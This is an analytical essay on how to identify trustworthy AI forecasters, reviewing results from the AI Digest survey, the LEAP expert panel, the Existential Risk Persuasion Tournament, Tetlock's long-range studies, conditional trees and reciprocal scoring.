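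AI Digest and the AI Futures Project launched a second survey to collect forecasts for 2026. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Once the year is over, the organizers could check whether people who scored well for 2025 did so again. But if AI progress is also fast in 2026, people who tend to expect fast progress may score well both times without having better judgment.

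One way around this is to score people on predicting which measures will rise fastest, since a general optimist has no advantage at that. The AI Futures Project staff did particularly well on Cybench, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. That pattern is more interesting than a high score from five aggressive benchmark forecasts, and it would be worth seeing whether they can repeat it.

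### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Each month the institute sends new questions to AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions, so LEAP has the comparison groups that the AI Digest survey lacked.

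The institute chose experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so it selected them largely by reputation, the method that Ericsson and Smith rejected. But LEAP could show whether those reputations are deserved, because many of its questions will have answers. Its members also can't do well just by dropping out after a lucky month, provided the institute counts everyone's forecasts.

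Panel members disagree enough to make such a check worthwhile. Murphy and colleagues divide the total variation in the forecasts into the uncertainty that each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. On questions where people could express uncertainty, disagreement accounts for 51% of the variation. Very little of this disagreement is between professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. If some members are much better forecasters than others, we probably can't identify them by profession.

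In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on the fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on questions such as coding benchmarks and seeing "what they believe about other topics". Near-term forecasts would then serve as a proxy task. So far, the institute's reports on individual surveys compare some group medians with early outcomes but don't rank the members.

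*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP could help identify which experts "update most appropriately" when new evidence arrives. Asking the same question repeatedly shows how forecasts change, but not whether the changes are appropriate. In its first survey and again nine months later, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

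The superforecasters changed their forecasts by about twice as much. They may have recognised important evidence sooner, started too low, or been swayed by a change in mood. To judge which update was appropriate, we would need to know how much the evidence from those nine months should have moved a reasonable person, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

### Early outcomes from the panel

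In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score cannot fall, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, and AI reached the score forecast for 2030 about four years early.

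This is a clear miss, but the benchmark is noisier than the percentages make it look. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A forecast of 14% meant that the best model would solve about two.

The question also counts only the best result. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If eight such models each took an independent set of problems, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would solve five or more. A forecaster who understood AI progress well but forgot that only the best result counts would have forecast too low a score. However, the miss fits a wider pattern, since the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated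 progress on three older benchmarks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

The other early result is about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the programming tasks AI can handle by how long a skilled human would need for them. LEAP asked for the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

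That had already passed the public's median and come close to those of the experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months of the year left. We can't call the experts wrong until the year ends. Even then, we could hardly use the question to judge whether experts are better than superforecasters, because their medians differ by six minutes.

A longer-range version of the question is much more useful because it tests how well forecasters judge the trend, which a one-year question barely does. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Both groups expected the horizon to double roughly every seven months during the rest of 2026. After that, the experts' medians imply a doubling about every two and a half to three years, and the superforecasters' imply one every 10 to 20 months. This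 comparison is rough because the medians of separate questions need not match any one person's view. By the end of 2028 we should know which group judged the trend better.

LEAP also includes questions about effects, such as how many junior staff large technology companies hire and how much money Americans lose to cybercrime. These questions could help with disagreements like the one between Lifland and Erdil, but they are difficult to word. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one about whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so forecasters who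 had correctly expected government intervention got no credit for it.

### What ranges show before the outcome

We can sometimes find a weakness in people's forecasts before the outcome is known. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, who made the GPT-4 prediction game, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. Most were ranges that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that many of these ranges were so narrow that they could not all be right.

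One question was what percentage of human participants an AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them. For example, if half the readers say 50% to 70% and the other half say 80% to 95%, at least half are wrong whatever the outcome.

A single question like this doesn't prove overconfidence, since well-calibrated people might all miss the same one. But Carlini found the same pattern across all the questions. If only half the ranges contain the answer on most questions, the overall share can't reach 90%.

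The AI Digest respondents did much better, with about 77% of their 80% ranges containing the outcome, averaged over seven questions. They forecast one year ahead instead of two to five, and giving a range was optional, so the people who gave one may have been more careful than most. People's ranges may also not widen enough as the forecast period gets longer. If so, good calibration over one year would be weak evidence of good calibration over twenty.

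Carlini's result is a reason to discount the confidence of the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which forecasters are better. A reader who answered 0 to 100% would be certain to include the right answer but would tell us nothing. A tester needs to know the outcomes to reward people for ranges that are both narrow and correct.

### Keeping the questions useful

LEAP or AI Digest would have to score the same forecasters over several years to find those who are consistently better than others. Few benchmarks stay useful that long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI progress is outpacing evaluations and that doubts about their reliability are growing. Once the best score on a benchmark approaches the maximum, everyone gives nearly the same forecast, so differences in skill no longer show.

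A tester can replace old benchmarks with new ones, but forecasters have no trend to extend for a benchmark that appeared last month. FrontierMath had this problem when the AI Digest survey opened, and a single model release changed the forecasts dramatically. New benchmarks may still be useful in a test, because transformative AI would also raise questions for which the recent trend is a poor guide. Including both familiar and new benchmarks could show whether people who extend trends well also forecast well when there is hardly any trend.

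## Whether short-run accuracy tells us whose long-run judgment to trust

To check whether good short-run forecasters also deserve trust about the rest of the century, researchers need short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions could be answered within about two years, and others were about 2100.

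### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. People first made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in teams, wrote up the main arguments and revised their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. It could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so it rewarded long-range forecasts by how well people predicted one another's answers.

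*The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that this design would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. But their forecasts remained far apart. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

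The participants may not be typical of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement says that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Effort also varied. One participant remembers a teammate who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

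### Experts, superforecasters and two simple rules

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field.

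Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But this isn't a fair test of expertise, because the participants had months, teammates and prizes, while the members of the public answered a survey. Some of the gap must reflect effort, and nobody has measured how much.

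However, the participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Philip Tetlock had found something similar in an earlier project, in which he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The average expert did slightly worse than algorithms that predicted more of the same, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*.

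The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the rules did well in the XPT partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of always predicting "no" will usually score better than even a well-informed forecaster on a small set of unlikely events.

Losing to such simple rules is still a problem for calling the participants experts. They meet Ericsson and Smith's definition, which only requires outperforming other people, but we consult experts to learn things we couldn't work out in a minute by extending a line on a chart. On most of these questions, the typical participant apparently did no better than the simple rules, despite months of work.

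Some forecasters may be able to recognise when a trend is about to break. For long-run AI judgment, this skill matters more than extending past trends, since transformative AI would break many of them. It is better measured by how much a person improves on simple trend-extending rules across all the questions, so that false alarms count against her. If we looked only at questions where the rules failed, someone who always predicts upheaval would score well.

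### Four results about AI

The no-change rule must have failed badly on AI. Language models did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

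| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Everyone underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. To judge how strongly this favours the experts, we can use the ratios in the last column, which statisticians call likelihood ratios. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply them:

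2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who began with no idea which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% confident that it was the experts.

But the four outcomes are far from independent, because they all reflect fast AI progress. Suppose progress could have been either fast or slow, and both groups agreed that each outcome had an 80% chance if it was fast and a 2% chance if it was slow. The experts' average forecast for the four outcomes was 24.6%, which implies that they gave fast progress a 29% chance. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% implies a 10% chance. Under this model, the probability of all four outcomes is almost exactly the probability of fast progress multiplied by 0.8⁴. Since both groups share the factor of 0.8⁴, the ratio between their probabilities for all four outcomes is only 29 to 10, or about 3 to 1. That would move someone who started with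 50% confidence in the experts to about 75%.

Early scores on questions about dates favour people who expect things to happen soon, which may make those scores a worse guide to long-run judgment. The Olympiad question, for example, was about the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve early only if AI won early. If AI had fallen short in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their caution.

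Experts' optimism also made them less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. The median climate expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. These were not the experts who forecast AI, but perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI this happened to be right.

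Another difficulty is that the four results are about the pace of AI, while the main dispute is about what AI will do to us. In a survey after the tournament, some participants estimated how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

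So even if both groups became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and benchmark scores are little evidence about that. Someone who predicted all four results correctly could still have an estimate of extinction risk that is much too high or much too low.

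### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines.

Short-run skill may well not carry over to long-run questions, but we can't infer this from a correlation between accuracy and beliefs. Suppose the best available evidence supports a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The accurate short-run forecasters all say 4% to 6%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Short-run skill carries over very well here, yet the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero because both groups average 5%.

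The correlation could also be strong without any skill carrying over. If people who are generally optimistic about technology did well on the 2024 questions and also expect AI to turn out well, the accurate forecasters would give lower estimates of the risk, but only because the same optimism influenced both sets of answers.

The spread of the estimates would be more informative. In the example, the accurate forecasters agree much more closely than the inaccurate ones. The institute's chart divides participants into four groups by accuracy and shows each group's median estimate, but not how much its members disagree. If the most accurate quarter agreed much more closely than the others, this would be weak evidence that they were responding to the same facts, since people who read the same forecasting websites may also agree.

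Alternatively, the test may have been too weak to find a relationship. With the single-question reliability of 0.05 assumed earlier, 38 questions give a reliability of about 0.67. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimated risk would then appear as about 0.24, and a study of 169 people would detect it roughly nine times in ten. It would detect a true correlation of 0.1 less than one time in five. On these assumptions, the XPT makes a strong relationship unlikely but could easily have missed a weak one.

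The test is much weaker if forecasting AI is a separate skill from forecasting carbon capture, because only the four AI questions would measure that skill. Those four questions have a reliability of only about 0.17, even ignoring how closely their outcomes depend on one another, so the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 falls to a little over a third.

Unstable estimates of extinction risk would weaken the correlation further. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate was about 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. If changing the format can reduce an estimate by a factor of 750,000, the estimate can hardly reflect a settled belief. An employee of the institute thinks the format would affect tournament participants less, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are more used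 to probabilities. That is plausible but needs testing.

We can't tell from the correlation whose long-run forecasts are more accurate, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. But on the questions that have resolved, neither the people who worry about AI nor those who don't were clearly worse, which weakens the popular argument that the other side is simply bad at forecasting.

This may be partly because they gave similar answers. The institute compared the participants who were most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. If two groups forecast nearly the same things for 2024, their scores can't differ much, no matter who is right about 2100.

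Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why strong believers in AI risk had extreme views about the distant future but not about the next few years. People may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and feel freer to do so when the outcome will come too late to embarrass them. But someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also forecast an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2080. To distinguish these explanations, we would have to ask such people what they expect to see shortly before AI becomes dangerous.

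People can also easily find successful forecasters who support whichever view they prefer. A commenter on the announcement noticed that several forecasters with strong results in a yearly contest, including the group Samotsvety, have higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admits that there are few such cases and that he may have noticed them because he shares the forecasters' view.

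### What the 2030 questions can add

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. The institute can then compare people's accuracy on the first 38 questions with their accuracy over eight years, which is a better test of whether skill carries over than comparing their accuracy with their beliefs.

The results could also suggest how fast accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. Karger and colleagues expected such a decline in their 2022 proposal but acknowledged that their projections were hypothetical. Comparing the two sets of scores will be valid only if the 2030 questions are otherwise about as hard as the earlier ones, which the institute would have to check.

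Some of the 2030 questions concern AI's effects, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. So if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, that would be very weak evidence against the experts, since they mostly didn't expect it either.

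By 2030 we should know whether the same people remain accurate over eight years. But scores on the AI questions will still depend largely on the pace of AI progress, as they did in the AI Digest survey. The institute plans to repeat the comparison with questions that resolve in 2050. In 2022 and again in the next two years, a smaller project, the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*, asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast public health, war, the economy and climate change one, two and twenty years ahead. The first twenty-year forecasts can be scored in 2042.

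### Forecasts that have already waited 25 years

Researchers have scored long-range forecasts on a few subjects outside AI. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these questions could first be resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analyse the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

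The questions were about which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, and which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly but not too slowly, in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. They wanted to avoid questions that nobody could answer, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and questions that anyone could answer. They admit that it didn't take a "geopolitical genius" to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a bomb.

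*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up from the same project, reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). If we pick at random one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the AUC is the probability that the forecasts gave the higher number to the one that did. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At 25 years, the specialists on nuclear proliferation had an AUC of 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. For border changes, the AUC was only 0.86 even at five years, and specialists had no advantage.

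*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also reports that the specialists' lead on proliferation grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. On borders, where they had no initial lead, accuracy fell faster. The proliferation result is the best evidence we have for using short-run accuracy to decide whose judgment to trust decades ahead, because the group that was better at five years was still better at 25.

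But there were only two subjects, so we can't tell whether a short-run advantage usually lasts or whether nuclear proliferation particularly suits specialists. A country needs years to build a bomb, and specialists know which countries have reactors, enriched uranium and hostile neighbours. Long-run AI questions might be similar if the main obstacles are things like chip factories and power stations, but less so if the outcome depends on research ideas that nobody has had yet.

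The AUC also measures only ranking, so it would be the same if a forecaster had halved all her probabilities. In debates about AI, the level of the probability is usually what matters. People disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 20%, and there is no set of similar cases to rank.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was a sideline to a bigger project, with small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for participants to think. Participants counted as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the subject as central to their professional identity, but these criteria don't test what they knew.

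They also checked how much the results depended on a few events by rescoring the forecasts as if some events had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so a single event could have changed a ranking that took 25 years to produce.

Long-range forecasts have a further complication, which is that someone can get the right answer by making two mistakes. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is

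1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Many people pay too little attention to the length of the period they are forecasting. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and a 41% chance within 25. Someone who says 40% for both periods is badly wrong about the first and almost exactly right about the second. A more careful forecaster who gives the right probability for each would score about the same as that person if we looked only at the 25-year forecasts. This is a reason to ask the same people about several horizons, as both Tetlock's study and the XPT did.

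### Old predictions about technology

Technology forecasts are more like forecasts about AI than border forecasts are. In 2012 Carie Mullins reviewed old technology forecasts for the Tauri Group, a consultancy, and found 2,092 that were specific and complete enough to check. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, which fits the XPT's result for trend extrapolation. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. When forecasters got a date wrong, it was more often too late than too early.

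Mullins also tried to build a model to predict which forecasts were accurate, but failed. The review compares methods, so it is of limited use for choosing people anyway. To know whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, we would need many short-run and long-run forecasts from each forecaster, and old reports rarely contain them.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned Mullins to do a second study, of long-range forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that the study's results were also hard to learn from, partly because so many of the forecasts were imprecisely worded. Open Philanthropy quotes one from 1975, that a satellite system would "acquire and relay data at gigabit rates" by 2000. Anyone judging that forecast would have to decide whether one brief transmission at that speed counts.

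Another forecast, from 1980, is hard to score even though it gives exact figures. It predicted that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. But the forecasters only had to predict the increase since 1975, and they overestimated that by about 12%. They stated no margin of error or probability, so we can't tell whether they were right by their own standards or compute a Brier score.

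Anyone who scores an old, vague forecast today already knows what happened. If a famous futurist wrote in 1970 that computers would "transform office work", a sympathetic judge will think of email and count it as a success, though in 1970 she might have agreed that the phrase meant the paperless office. The judge can reduce this bias by removing the author's name and having several people interpret each forecast before they look up the outcome, but they will already know the outcome for well-known technologies. Sometimes nobody can look it up. Open Philanthropy points out that the statistics a forecaster had in mind may no longer exist by the time the forecast falls due.

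Reviewers can leave out the vague forecasts, as Mullins did, but then the rest may not be typical. People probably write more precisely about subjects they can already measure, such as the speed of a computer chip, than about how a technology will change society. A good record on measurable subjects wouldn't be strong evidence of good judgment about social change.

The XPT avoided most of these problems by fixing the wording and asking for probabilities in advance. The drawback is that its longest forecasts are only four years old.

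### Choosing near-term questions by what they would change

Most of the XPT's early questions had little to do with extinction, so it's not surprising that the answers didn't settle much. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find near-term questions whose answers would matter more. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would substantially change it. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

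The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind.

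A simplified version of the calculation takes the average size of the change. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and considers two questions:

- The first event is 40% likely. If it happens she will move to 8%, and if not to 3%. The average change is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 percentage points.
- The second event is much more alarming but only 1% likely. If it happens she will move to 50%, and if not to about 4.5%. The average change is 0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.9 points.

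In each case, her current 5% is the weighted average of the two possible later values, as consistency requires. The first question is more useful on this measure, since the second will almost certainly resolve "no" and barely change her forecast. Karger and colleagues made the same point earlier about nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of extinction but is extremely unlikely, while small naval clashes in the South China Sea are fairly likely but would hardly change it. The best questions are about events that fall between these two in both likelihood and effect on the risk.

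McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country by 2030, for instance by imposing asset freezes that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or by stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

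But the best questions would still leave most of the uncertainty in place, even though they are nine times as informative as the usual ones. McCaslin and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information. The highest average was 6.34%, for a question about large-scale deaths from AI that won't resolve until 2050. The question about restrictions on people's lives scored 3.55%, and the best popular question scored 0.28%.

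These scores also depend entirely on eight people's predictions of what they would believe if certain events happened. They had to make these difficult conditional forecasts very quickly, and people may not know how they will react to an event. The superforecasters in the study were relatively sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were all highly concerned, so a question whose answer would change the superforecasters' minds might have little effect on the experts.

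The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems do what their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI behaviour, because theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded them but real examples might.

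Conditional trees are better suited to learning about AI risk than to finding out who judges it well. When an event in the tree happens, everyone can update their estimate of the risk, including people who forecast the event badly. The result is evidence that one forecaster is better than another only if they gave the event different probabilities, and it matters for the long run only if the event makes the long-run outcome more or less likely.

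Trees also let us check whether people change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees: AI Risk* (2024) lets anyone record forecasts on four of the most informative of these questions. If the forecaster in the example sees the first event happen and still says 5%, either she has learned something else that reassured her or she was wrong about what would change her mind.

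## Scoring judgment when no outcome is available

A tester cannot yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, but can compare it with other people's forecasts for the same year and with the forecaster's other probabilities, which ought to be consistent with it. Several scoring methods use such comparisons. The XPT's organisers used one when they rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range answers.

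### Predicting what the other group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts when no outcome is available. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that don't communicate. Everyone answers the same question, for example how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The organiser then pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a forecast 20 points from that median is penalised four times as heavily as one 10 points away.

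If a forecaster expects the other group to be capable and to have researched the question carefully, her best guess about their median forecast should be close to her best guess about the truth. But forecasters could also match one another without doing any research.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer to the pandemic question. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick internet search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say 500 million, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so the outcome is stable. But it's equally stable if all three say 100 million or all three say 0.

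Three assumptions are supposed to remove the lazy outcomes. Anna always works hard, whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, but they needn't know who. Everyone believes that people who work hard will arrive at the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can't win by saying 0, and Karger and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is for all three to say 500 million.

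Bob and Charlie both saying 0 is also a stable outcome. They would win nothing, but neither could win anything by switching alone, because the prize requires all three to agree. This is a minor flaw, since they can't win the prize by saying 0 but might by saying 500 million.

A bigger problem is that one forecaster like Anna isn't enough when the organiser uses medians. If Anna says 500 million and the other eleven members of her team say 0, the team's median is still 0, and the other team does best by saying 0 too. Most members have to be diligent, and everyone has to expect this of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if a tournament includes many poor forecasters, the good ones will foresee the poor answer and give it themselves. The method therefore depends on choosing people who have already forecast well on other questions.

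### When a forecaster expects to disagree

Karger and colleagues also have a model for people who care about the truth as well as the prize. Suppose a forecaster puts weight α on being close to the truth and weight π on being close to the others' average. Her best forecast is then

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

If she expects the others to agree with her on average, this is her own estimate. But suppose she thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is 20% and expects the others to average 1%. With α = 1 and π = 3, she should say (20 + 3 × 1)/4, or about 6%. A larger prize would bring her answer closer to 1%. In the model, larger prizes also make people work harder, so when forecasters know they disagree, raising the prize to get more effort also makes their answers conform more to what they expect others to say.

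The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person sees an independent piece of evidence that is correct on average. Nobody then has reason to expect the others to be biased, and the errors cancel in a large group. The assumption also rules out shared errors, which are the main worry in judgments about AI.

Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they expect the other group to miss. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team should help with a published article, but less with an unusual argument that most members read and reject.

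### A test on questions with answers

To see whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues first tried it on ten questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021 they asked people on Prolific, an online survey platform, to forecast figures for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. After excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave logically impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups:

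- The Brier group had 423 people. The five whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each.
- The reciprocal group had 428 people. The five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters won $100 each.
- The control group had 433 people, five of whom won $100 in a lottery.

The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better. The first column covers people's central estimates only, and the second also covers the other percentiles they gave.

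| Group | Central estimates | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the control group. On the fuller measure, the reciprocal group was significantly less accurate than the Brier group (p = 0.03) and improved on the control group by only about two-thirds as much. This is still a good result, because reciprocal scoring never uses the outcome.

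The payment may have worked mainly by making people try harder. The reciprocal group spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group. On some questions, the reciprocal group was no better than the control group at matching the panel. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group said about 122,000 and the control group about 117,000.

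The superforecasters on the panel were competing to be closest to the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a direct reason to be right. For a question about 2100, each group would be predicting another group that is only trying to predict it in return. This experiment didn't test that arrangement.

### A test on policies

In the second study, each team did have to predict the other's answers. In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. They asked both teams how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of eleven single policies, such as a mask mandate, or each of two bundles of policies.

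They specified that the policy would be introduced immediately because ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster might expect more deaths under a mandate even if she thinks masks save lives. A question about the level of AI risk under strict regulation would have the same problem, because governments might adopt such regulation only after a serious accident.

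The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020.

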